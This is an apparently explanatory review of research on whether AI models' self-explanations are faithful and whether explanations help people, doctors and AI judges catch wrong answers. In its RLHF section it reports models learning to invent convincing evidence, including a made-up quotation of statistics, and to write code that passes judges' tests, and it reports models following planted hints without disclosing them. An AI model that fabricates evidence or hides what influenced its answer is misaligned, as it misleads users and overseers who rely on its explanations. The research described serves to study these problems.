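- *Sufficiency* is the fall in that probability when only the highlighted words remain. A small fall is good, because it means that the highlighted words were nearly enough for the answer.
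- *Comprehensiveness* is the fall when the highlighted words are deleted. A large fall is good, because it means that the answer depended on them.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that these two measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. The proof uses four unnamed features, but its numbers also apply to the words of a short film review, "Slow, dull, overlong, lifeless." Suppose a model assigns a probability of 1.00 to this review being negative. One explanation highlights "dull" and "overlong", and another "overlong" and "lifeless".

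| Highlighted words | Probability with only these words | Probability without these words | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull, overlong | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| overlong, lifeless | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

The first explanation scores higher on sufficiency because "dull" and "overlong" preserve more of the model's confidence on their own. The second scores higher on comprehensiveness because removing "overlong" and "lifeless" leaves almost no confidence. This difference doesn't imply a measurement error. Words can combine with or substitute for one another, so the pair that preserves the most confidence on its own may not be the pair whose removal reduces it most.

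A method that deletes one word at a time gives another ranking. With the same model, removing "slow" lowers the probability by 0.60, "dull" by 0.15, "overlong" by 0.10 and "lifeless" by 0.05. An explanation that reports those four numbers records exactly what each deletion does. But if a developer highlights the top two words, "slow" and "dull", that highlight scores worse than both of the others on sufficiency (0.95) and comprehensiveness (0.70).

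Some researchers have concluded from such conflicts that certain measures are too unreliable for real use. Shanklin and colleagues think the problem is the requirement itself, which doesn't specify what an explanation claims about the model. For example, highlighting "overlong" and "lifeless" might mean that those words were enough for a negative verdict, or that the verdict would have changed without them. They advise deciding which claim matters to the people who will use the explanation, then choosing a test of that claim. They apply this approach to the notices that US lenders send to people they refuse.

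This is sensible, but it makes a bare statement that a system's explanations are "faithful" much less informative. A company could try several measures and publish the most flattering result, so anyone relying on that result would need to know which measure the company used and why.

### Do the tests' assumptions hold for language models?

Choosing the right claim to test doesn't help if the test is invalid. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that most existing tests are unsuitable for self-explanations because they rely on three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified in 2020, before language models became widespread.

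One assumption behind tests of faithfulness is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. This is hard to apply to language models, because the same model can give different answers and explanations when asked the same question twice. Another assumption is that a model gives similar answers to similar inputs only if it reasons about them similarly. But removing a comma or asking for an explanation can change a language model's answer. The last is that each part of the input contributes to the answer independently, so researchers can measure a part's importance by removing it. But language models sometimes still report a review's sentiment after every word expressing it has been removed.

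Researchers can measure the effect of random variation by repeating the test. Mayne and colleagues did so with Qwen 3 32B and calculated that a predictor who always knew the model's most likely answer would reach an NSG of 77.8%, compared with the 35.6% that the explanations achieved. Inconsistent answers therefore limit the possible score, but they don't account for most of the shortfall. They also tried three versions of their instructions on three of the datasets, and the scores stayed between 26% and 30%. This suggests that the wording of the instructions has little effect on overall scores, though a change as small as an extra comma could still affect the answer to a particular question.

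The objection about removing words is more serious. Suppose an explanation attributes a review's negative label to the word "boring", but the model still labels the review negative after a researcher deletes that word. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that this can be evidence of unfaithfulness. But the model may have relied on "boring" in the original review and used something else, such as its general knowledge of film reviews, once the word was gone. A deletion test shows how the model handles the edited review, and the researcher has to assume that it handled the original similarly.

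Mayne and colleagues reduce this problem by taking their second patient from the same dataset of real records as the first. Altering one fact at a time can produce impossible people, such as a woman in her thirties who went through the menopause at 40 or later, but with real records the model always receives a description of someone plausible. The method works most easily for questions whose facts fit into a table. The researchers also extended it to a set of written questions about social stereotypes, where two models scored 9.4% and 2.9%. It is still unclear how to apply it to the long, open-ended answers that people mostly ask chatbots for.

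### Why models' explanations tend to be plausible

A language model first learns by predicting text that people wrote, so it learns to give the reasons a person would give, as Claude did when it described carrying the 1. If the model happens to use the same factors people do, its explanation will also be fairly faithful. This may partly explain why one model's explanation so often helps predict another's answers.

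Developers then usually train the model on human approval, using *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). They train a second model to imitate people's judgements of the language model's outputs, then train the language model to get higher scores from that second model. Since the judges can't tell from the text whether an explanation is faithful, they reward it for being clear and convincing, and reward faithfulness only when it coincides with something they can see.

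Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how reinforcement learning from human feedback affects people's ability to spot wrong answers. They used two models with seven billion parameters each. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answer, and the other wrote short programs. They rewarded the first model using either general ratings of chatbots or people's judgements of answers to the same kind of question. They rewarded the second for any program that passed the two simplest tests, as a stand-in for human approval, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check code with a few simple tests.

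They then recruited 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students of computing or electronics, who had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and source of approval | Rise in human approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that judges accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general chatbot ratings | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
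| Passages, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The training barely improved the answers, but it made people approve of them more often. Before training, the model defending a wrong answer might start by arguing for one option and end by arguing for the other. Afterwards it argued consistently and invented more convincing evidence. In one case it made up a quotation full of economic statistics, and a judge cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing. The programming model began to write code that was hard to read but passed the judges' own tests.

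Wen and colleagues studied correctness and did not check whether the models' arguments matched their computation. The models were small and are now old, and judges with more time might have caught more errors. But the experiment does show that a model can become more persuasive without becoming more accurate, and it suggests that the cause was what the models were rewarded for. When the researchers rewarded them for being right, the answers improved, and the wrong ones misled people far less often.

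Later training can also make explanations more faithful. Mayne and colleagues applied their test to Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released copies from each stage of training. While the models were learning to predict text, the NSG stayed flat or fell. It generally rose during the later stages, which included training on people's preferences and on problems with checkable answers, and reached 34.3% in the most heavily trained version. The main exception was a stage that taught some models to answer without reasoning first, which lowered the NSG.

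These findings are compatible because the two experiments measured different things. Mayne and colleagues averaged over all of a model's answers, most of which were to routine questions where a misleading explanation had little benefit. Wen and colleagues looked separately at the wrong answers, where the best way to win approval was to make a bad argument look good. The same training can teach a model both to describe its usual behavior more accurately and to defend its mistakes more convincingly.

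## Do explanations help people notice when an AI is wrong?

If a model can give convincing explanations for wrong answers, its explanations help people notice mistakes only when they make wrong answers look different from right ones. Experiments suggest they don't often do this. Explanations usually lead people to accept more of an AI's answers, sometimes including more of the wrong ones. They help most when they include something people can check.

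### Early experiments

Several early studies reported that explanations improved people's decisions, but in those studies the AI was far more accurate than the people. In one, participants trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with an AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Anything that persuaded participants to agree with the AI more often would have raised their score, whether or not it helped them notice the AI's mistakes.

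Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out this flaw and designed an experiment to avoid it. They recruited 1,626 people online and chose questions that the AI and unaided people got right about equally often. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. Those with AI help saw the AI's answer and confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. For the logic questions, it was a short argument for the AI's answer, written by a person.

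On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, the AI scored 84%, and people who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%. Those who also saw highlights supporting the answer scored 88%. The highlights changed the average little because they tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong. Explanations also lowered accuracy on the logic questions that the AI got wrong. But on the book reviews, they made people 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on those reviews unaided, and participants learned after each answer whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants saw the AI make obvious mistakes and began to rely on it less.

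Language models can explain their answers in fluent prose. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to check 20 claims each, half of them false. The claims came from a game in which players try to fool one another. Some participants saw only the claims, while others also saw Wikipedia passages, ChatGPT's verdict with an explanation, or both. A final group saw two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

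ChatGPT's ordinary explanations reached the right verdict on 78% of the claims. People who read them were right 74% of the time, compared with 73% for people who read the passages and 59% for people with no help. Explanation readers took one minute per claim, while passage readers took two and a half. But the explanation readers' accuracy depended heavily on whether ChatGPT was right.

| What people saw with the claim | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
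|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanation and passages | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

When ChatGPT was wrong about a claim, people who read its explanation judged the claim less accurately than people with no help. Showing people arguments for and against the claim largely solved that problem, but it lowered their accuracy on claims that ChatGPT got right. ChatGPT was right more than three times as often as it was wrong, so overall accuracy fell.

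The people with no help never saw ChatGPT's verdict, so the verdict may have contributed as much as the explanation to the fall from 49% to 35%. Bansal and colleagues had avoided this problem by showing their comparison group the AI's answer too.

Participants who caught a wrong explanation most often noticed that it contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT called a claim false and then listed facts that supported it. Newer models may give readers fewer such clues. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, training on human approval taught a model to argue consistently for its wrong answers.

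### Arguments written to order

In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) told three models, all now old, to convince an audience that a wrong answer to a common-sense question was definitely correct. People rated how convincing the answer was before and after reading the explanation. GPT-4's explanations raised the average rating from 2.96 to 3.53 out of 5, while Claude's raised it only from 3.66 to 3.72 and GPT-3.5's from 3.74 to 3.84.

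The researchers deliberately picked wrong answers that were only slightly worse than the right ones. One question asked what the government sometimes has too much of, and GPT-3.5 argued for "trouble". The answer key marks that as wrong, but a reader who found the argument convincing hadn't made much of a mistake.

Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, tested right answers as well. They took 100 common-sense questions, half of them about social situations, and had GPT-4o argue for and against one right and one wrong answer to each. They collected 3,000 ratings of how likely the answers were, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), and compared them with ratings that other people had given without seeing any arguments.

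Palta and colleagues found that an argument for a wrong answer raised its rating by almost half a point, but an argument for a right answer lowered its rating, by 0.26 on the social questions and 0.44 on the others. They suggest that when someone argues for the obvious, people take it as a sign of doubt. On the social questions, the gap between the ratings of right and wrong answers shrank from 1.76 points to 1.03, and to 0.97 with arguments on both sides. On questions people can already answer from common sense, even a balanced explanation may do more harm than good.

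People's own knowledge also mattered in *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026). In this experiment, 205 people each saw 40 exam questions on subjects from medicine to history, each with an AI's answer and explanation. Ten of the answers were right and thirty were wrong. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they had based it on.

Participants relied mainly on the explanation about 65% of the time. In those cases, average trust was 4.59 for right answers and 4.53 for wrong ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When they relied on their own knowledge, average trust was 5.76 for right answers and 4.47 for wrong ones. Everyone saw explanations, so we can't tell from this experiment whether people would have trusted wrong answers less without them.

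In all three studies, the researchers chose an answer and had a model write text to support it. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite the studies as evidence that self-explanations can persuade people of wrong answers. But the results show how persuasive a model can be on request, and it may write differently when it explains an answer it reached itself.

### Reading a model's own reasoning

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed 125 people answers that DeepSeek R1, an open reasoning model, had reached itself. The questions were maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow much of the material but usually couldn't solve the problems. Each judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

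| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| R1's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who read R1's full reasoning accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more wrong ones, so they were better at telling the two apart. They still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Palod and colleagues draw a more alarming conclusion in their abstract, that reasoning and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Each percentage comes from about 100 judgements, so chance could easily explain differences of a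 few points in how often people accepted wrong answers, including the apparent advantage of arguments on both sides.

Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes most often for the one-sided arguments, at 83%, compared with only 56.5% for the full reasoning. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments after R1 had answered, and it had not solved the problem itself.

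### AI judges

Developers often use AI models to judge other models' answers during training and testing, and explanations can mislead these judges too. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 AI judges on 180 questions about medical images, charts and other pictures, each with a proposed answer.

The main measure was the *correct rejection rate*, the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects. It averaged 42.4% when the judges saw only the answers and 29.7% when each answer came with a plain explanation. With explanations, the judges also rejected fewer right answers, 12.6% instead of 23.3%. These changes largely cancelled out, so overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

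The judges might have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, or they might simply have become more lenient. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates these possibilities with two formulas:

discriminability = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of right answers rejected)

strictness = ½ × [z(share of wrong answers rejected) + z(share of right answers rejected)]

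Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and lower percentages become negative. With the average rates above, discriminability rises from 0.54 to 0.61, while strictness falls from −0.46 to −0.84. Cai and colleagues calculated both for each judge separately and also found that the judges became more lenient without clearly getting better or worse at telling answers apart.

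Text that gave no specific reasons did not make the judges more lenient, so the content of the explanations seems to matter. Explanations did not make every judge more lenient, since Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when given them.

### Can the reader check the answer?

Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. Both had worked on the experiment by Bansal and colleagues.

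Suppose an AI says that there is a route through a maze. A person given only that answer has to trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the route, the person can check in a few seconds whether it reaches the exit without crossing a wall. If it does, the drawing proves that the answer is correct, even if the AI guessed that a route existed and only found one afterwards. In that case, the drawing would still be an unfaithful account of how the AI reached its answer.

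The check has limits even in a maze. If the drawn route goes through a wall, another route may still exist. And if the question is which of three exits is closest, Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest route to each.

An explanation that people can check could make even an inaccurate AI useful. Fok and Weld imagine someone who solves 80% of problems alone, helped by an AI that solves only 10%. If the person can always tell when the AI is right, they can accept those answers and attempt the rest themselves. Their expected score is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.82, slightly better than working alone.

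A forecast is much harder to check. Suppose an AI predicts that a loan applicant will default, and faithfully explains that it relied mainly on two missed payments and a short time in the current job. A loan officer can confirm both facts, but they don't establish that the applicant will default. Two people with identical applications may get the same forecast, but one may repay and the other default. No explanation based on those applications could help the officer predict which one will repay.

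A faithful explanation can still expose a wrong prediction by showing that the system relied on something absurd. Fok and Weld mention a lung cancer system that highlights a mark outside the lung, but they think such obvious warnings are rare because an AI often makes mistakes for sensible reasons. An AI can also be right for a bad reason, so someone who rejects its answer because of the explanation may be rejecting a correct one.

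To support their theory, Fok and Weld reviewed 29 tasks from earlier experiments, looking for cases where people and AI together did better than either alone. This happened in all five tasks where they judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, it also happened when people saw only the AI's answers and confidence.

The pattern is impressive, but Fok and Weld themselves classified the explanations, after the results were known. Their test is also demanding. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, ChatGPT's explanations raised people's accuracy from 59% to 74%, but they would fail the test because ChatGPT alone scored 78%. They would still help someone who would otherwise check the claims unaided.

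Fok and Weld conclude that for a single decision, being able to verify the answer matters more than having a faithful explanation. This is clearly right for the maze. But nobody can verify the answer about the loan in time, so the officer has to decide how far to trust the system in general. Faithful explanations of many past forecasts could help with that, and Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help people find a system's faults and learn what it can do.

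### Would faithful explanations do better?

The experiments above vary whether people see an explanation, what kind they see, or whether the AI's answer is right. They don't compare faithful explanations with unfaithful ones, so they can't tell us whether faithful explanations would have helped people catch more mistakes. An experiment that isolated faithfulness might work like this:

1. Researchers choose a system whose workings they know, such as the film-review program with its twenty-word rule.
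2. They write a faithful and an unfaithful explanation for each of its answers, including the wrong ones.
3. A separate group rates how convincing the explanations are, and the researchers keep only pairs with similar ratings.
4. They randomly assign each participant to see either faithful or unfaithful explanations, with the same answers in both groups.
5. They compare how many wrong answers each group accepts, and how well each group predicts the system's next answers.

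Matching the ratings ensures that any difference comes from faithfulness rather than plausibility. But it also removes faithful explanations that alert people by sounding strange, like the day-of-the-week explanation in the epilepsy example. Researchers would therefore need to repeat the experiment without matching to learn the full effect of faithful explanations.

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, came close to this design by varying both the accuracy of a text classifier and how truthfully its explanations represented it. Accuracy affected people's trust more than explanations did, and truthful explanations did not persuade people to trust a bad classifier. Nonsensical explanations could reduce trust, but they are implausible as well as potentially unfaithful, so this result doesn't isolate the effect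 of faithfulness. Trust is also an indirect measure of whether people catch particular mistakes.

In a later experiment with language models, *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked 99 people to imagine they were reporters choosing a headline with an AI's help. Some of the AI's suggestions came with ordinary explanations, and others with explanations the researchers had told the model to make false. When participants rated the suggestions one at a time, they trusted both kinds about equally. When they ranked them side by side, they trusted the ones with false explanations less.

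Sharma and colleagues assumed that the ordinary explanations were faithful, and the false ones may just have been less convincing. Even so, people told the two kinds apart only when they could compare them, and chatbot users normally see just one explanation.

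## Do doctors and patients need faithful explanations?

Doctors can often tell when a piece of evidence has no place in a diagnosis, so a faithful explanation should be more useful to them than to most people. The best-known example comes from a 1990s project that trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. Caruana and colleagues retold it in 2015 in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. One model consisted of readable rules, and under one of those rules, having asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk of death.

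The pattern existed only because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so good that fewer of them died. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent home some of the people who most needed that treatment. The researchers decided not to use the project's most accurate model, a neural network, on patients because it had probably learned the same pattern and might have learned others that nobody could see.

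As in the epilepsy example, a plausible explanation would have hidden the problem, perhaps by citing a patient's age and blood pressure. A faithful one would have mentioned asthma, and almost any doctor would have seen that the prediction was backwards.

But the researchers caught this mistake themselves, before the system reached any patients. People who vet a system can spend weeks studying how it behaves across thousands of cases. A doctor at work has a few minutes and wants to know whether one diagnosis is right, which is harder for an explanation to show.

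### Testing instead of explaining

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that in medicine, a system's accuracy should matter more than whether anyone can explain it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without fully understanding why it works. They trust these drugs because of their results. London also warned that medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, so a treatment that makes sense in theory may not work.

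For example, in the 1980s, doctors gave many heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats. Irregular heartbeats can cause sudden death, so doctors had a convincing explanation for why the drugs should save lives. But a large trial later found that patients taking some of these drugs died more often than patients taking a placebo.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam made a more technical case in 2021, in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. One method they criticised was the heat map, which colours the parts of an image that most influenced a model. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia from a chest X-ray, and the heat map highlights part of one lung. The model may have relied on the cloudy patch that a radiologist would look for, or on the edge of the heart or a texture that means nothing to a person. The heat map is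 the same in each case, and a doctor will tend to assume that the model used the cloudy patch. The researchers thought such methods could help developers examine a system as a whole, but advised against relying on them for individual patients. They wanted thorough testing instead, including at hospitals that had supplied none of the training data.

The asthma rule is a good counterexample to part of this argument. A test on more hospital records would have found the rule accurate, since pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often under the usual care. London could answer that this tests the wrong thing, because the hospital wanted to know what would happen if it sent patients home. But a trial of sending them home would have put people with asthma at risk, while reading the rule exposed the problem without endangering anyone.

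Drugs are also an awkward comparison because they usually go through large trials before doctors can prescribe them. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) looked for trials of every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 were linked to registered trials that followed patients forward in time, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Many of the rest have presumably been tested for accuracy on stored data, but that is much weaker evidence than we have for aspirin.

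London, and Ghassemi and colleagues, are right that a good explanation can't replace testing. But testing as thorough as they want is rare, so faithful explanations still help whoever decides whether to adopt a system. Whether explanations also help a doctor with an individual patient depends on how faithful medical explanations are and what doctors do with them.

### Are medical explanations faithful?

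*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Without interference, these commercial models, which have since been superseded, got between 86% and 92% right.

In one test, the researchers added a line that named one option as correct. When this hint was wrong, ChatGPT followed it 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, while the other two almost never did. The researchers searched the explanations for particular wordings, so they may have missed subtle acknowledgements.

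Models trained to follow instructions may well agree with a user who states the answer, as Afolabi and colleagues concede. But doctors give similar hints in ordinary use. A doctor who writes "I think this is pneumonia, what do you think?" may get back "pneumonia" with a list of medical reasons and mistake it for an independent second opinion. An explanation that listed the doctor's own guess as the deciding factor would be much more useful.

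The researchers also tried a subtler trick, showing the models three worked examples in which the right answer was always B, much as Turpin and colleagues had done with A in 2023. The models wrongly chose B on only 1% or 2% of the questions that followed, so the trick had hardly any influence for their explanations to disclose.

The study's most striking figure comes from a third test, which worked like this:

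1. The model answers a question and explains itself in up to five steps. Each step includes a short quotation, copied exactly from the question.
2. The researchers go back to the question and replace one of those quotations with the word "redacted".
3. The model answers the edited question.
4. If its answer changes, the researchers count that step as having mattered.

Only about 10% of the steps mattered by this standard. Afolabi and colleagues think this probably means the explanations were mostly rationalisations.

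The test has a serious weakness, because after it deletes some of the evidence about a patient, the model can still work out the answer from the rest. One question describes a six-month-old boy with repeated bacterial infections, light skin and silver hair. Some of his white blood cells contain large bubbles with microbes inside. The answer is Chediak–Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited disorder. Without the silver hair, the skin and the blood cells still point to the same disorder. A doctor who had relied on the hair would therefore give the same answer without it, and so would a model that had faithfully reported relying on it.

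Exam questions often contain several clues to the same answer, so we should expect a low figure even from faithful explanations. In *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) make the general point that removing one step can't distinguish a step the model didn't need from one that repeats information still in the question. In their review, they found no other clinical study that used this method. Afolabi and colleagues call their result a lower bound.

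They also report that deletions did more good than harm, which would be strange if the answers depended on the quoted evidence. But ChatGPT's accuracy fell by two points on average after a deletion, and Claude's and Gemini's also fell. They had compared how often a deletion corrected an answer ChatGPT had got wrong with how often it spoiled one it had got right. The rate of correction was 28 percentage points higher, but ChatGPT had got only eight questions wrong and 92 right, so on average a deletion spoiled more answers than it corrected.

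Mayne and colleagues' prediction tests are more encouraging, since explanations improved predictions most on the records of diabetes patients. So language models' medical explanations seem to contain information about how the models weigh symptoms and test results. But they can still leave out an obvious influence, such as the model having been told the answer.

### A trial in which the AI looked at the wrong thing

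In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues published a trial in *JAMA* that came close to testing the argument for faithfulness. They gave 457 US hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. For some patients, the clinicians also saw an AI model's predictions, and about half of the clinicians saw heat maps with those predictions.

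Some of the predictions came from deliberately biased models. One tended to predict pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat maps could reveal this bias by highlighting areas of low bone density, which is common in old age but isn't a sign of pneumonia.

Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. Normal AI predictions raised that by 2.9 points, or by 4.4 with heat maps. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with heat maps, and the difference between those two losses is small enough to be due to chance.

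Jabbour and colleagues' results count against the idea that doctors will spot a flawed diagnosis once they can see what the AI relied on. But they are stronger evidence against heat maps than against faithful explanations in general. A coloured patch over a bone is a poor way to tell a busy clinician that the model has estimated the patient's age. A sentence such as "this prediction rests mainly on the patient's age" would be just as faithful and much harder to miss.

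### Explanations of skin disease

Language models can put an explanation into sentences, and two groups of researchers have tested how this affects medical decisions. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) recruited 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians for *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026.

The members of the public looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed a harmless mole or a melanoma, which is a dangerous skin cancer. An AI gave its own diagnosis for each photograph, and was right for ten and wrong for two. Everyone saw the AI's confidence. Some also saw a heat map, some saw similar photographs with the same diagnosis, and some read an explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that could process images. The table shows how the AI's help changed people's accuracy, in percentage points.

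| What people saw with the AI's diagnosis | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| GPT-4V's explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

GPT-4V's explanations raised scores the most when the AI was right and lowered them the most when it was wrong. They led to the best overall score because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. Compared with showing the diagnosis alone, they raised scores by 4.8 points on the photographs the AI got right and lowered them by 6.5 on those it got wrong. If those effects stayed the same for a worse AI, the explanations would lower the overall score when it was right less than about 58% of the time, since 4.8 × 0.58 is roughly equal to 6.5 × 0.42.

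That calculation treats every mistake as equally bad, which is wrong in medicine. Mistaking a cancer for a harmless mole can be fatal, while mistaking a harmless mole for cancer leads to an unnecessary appointment and some worry. Most of the improvement came from people recognising harmless moles.

The wrong explanations usually contained some truth. In one case the AI mistook an unusual but benign mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V explained that the mole's two halves didn't match. Asymmetry is a real warning sign, and the mole was somewhat asymmetrical. The participants had all seen a tutorial on such signs, which may have made the explanation more convincing without equipping them to judge it. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News article, that members of the public found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

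The physicians had the much harder task of naming the disease in each photograph, and without AI their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time. AI help raised their accuracy by an average of 21.5 percentage points. A diagnosis alone helped them most, at 25.8 points, and GPT-4V's explanations helped least, at 17.7, though this difference could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed.

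Xu and colleagues conclude that medical expertise protected the physicians from bad advice. That may be true, but the physicians were already wrong almost nine times out of ten, so their accuracy could not fall much further. A physician who replaced a wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would get the same score.

To support their conclusion, the researchers gave the same task to 320 medical students and found more "deferential" participants among them, meaning people who were right only on photographs that the AI also got right. But that definition also covers someone who ignored the AI and didn't know the answers to the few cases it got wrong, which is more likely for a student. Some physicians were deferential too. Among those who read GPT-4V's explanations, the share was 19 points higher when they saw the AI's diagnosis before making their own.

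The explanations did clearly help physicians judge when they were right. Without AI, the correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was only 0.08. With GPT-4V's explanations, it was 0.49. A physician who knows when to be unsure can order another test or call a specialist, so this benefit may matter more than a few points of accuracy.

### Who wrote the explanations?

In this study, Xu and colleagues trained separate image classifiers to make the diagnoses, then sent each diagnosis to GPT-4V and told it to write an explanation for either a member of the public or a physician. GPT-4V explained the wrong diagnoses as well as the right ones. It had no information about how the classifier had reached its conclusion, so it could at best guess at the classifier's reasoning.

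Such explanations are designed to be plausible and are faithful only by chance. The study is therefore good evidence of how convincing explanations affect patients, but it can't show whether faithful ones would do better.

The heat maps and similar photographs depend on the classifier's internal calculations, so they are more likely to be faithful than GPT-4V's text. They did less harm than the text when the AI was wrong, but they also helped less when it was right. The heat maps made little difference compared with showing the diagnosis alone, as Ghassemi and colleagues' criticism would lead us to expect. (Ghassemi also co-authored this study.) People may have trusted the text more because it was easier to understand, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of faithfulness.

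### Explanations of scans

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 patients, each from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or a diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation.

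| Format of the advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% (top choice) | 2.5 points | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| Step-by-step explanation | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

(Where the last column gives a range, the figure depended on whether the accompanying explanation was correct.)

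Only the step-by-step explanations clearly beat having no AI. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that these explanations helped radiologists judge when to follow GPT-4 and when to overrule it. The last column barely supports this, because radiologists who read step-by-step explanations followed about as many of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses as those who saw hardly any explanation. They seem better at rejecting its errors only when compared with the group that saw five diagnoses.

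GPT-4 was also more accurate when it explained itself step by step, getting 16 of the 20 cases right compared with 15 when it gave only the diagnosis. One extra case is worth up to five percentage points, so it could account for much of the 7.2-point gap between the two groups of radiologists. The step-by-step group was still ahead after a statistical adjustment for whether GPT-4 was right. But when the researchers looked only at cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, they found no significant benefit from the step-by-step explanations. That comparison is inconclusive because it leaves out some of the cases where the format may have mattered most.

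The weak result for the ranked lists is surprising, because a list of alternatives ought to encourage doubt. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that seeing five diagnoses makes doctors think the list is complete, so they stop looking for a sixth. However, the cases with wrong diagnoses differed between formats, so some of those diagnoses may have been harder to reject.

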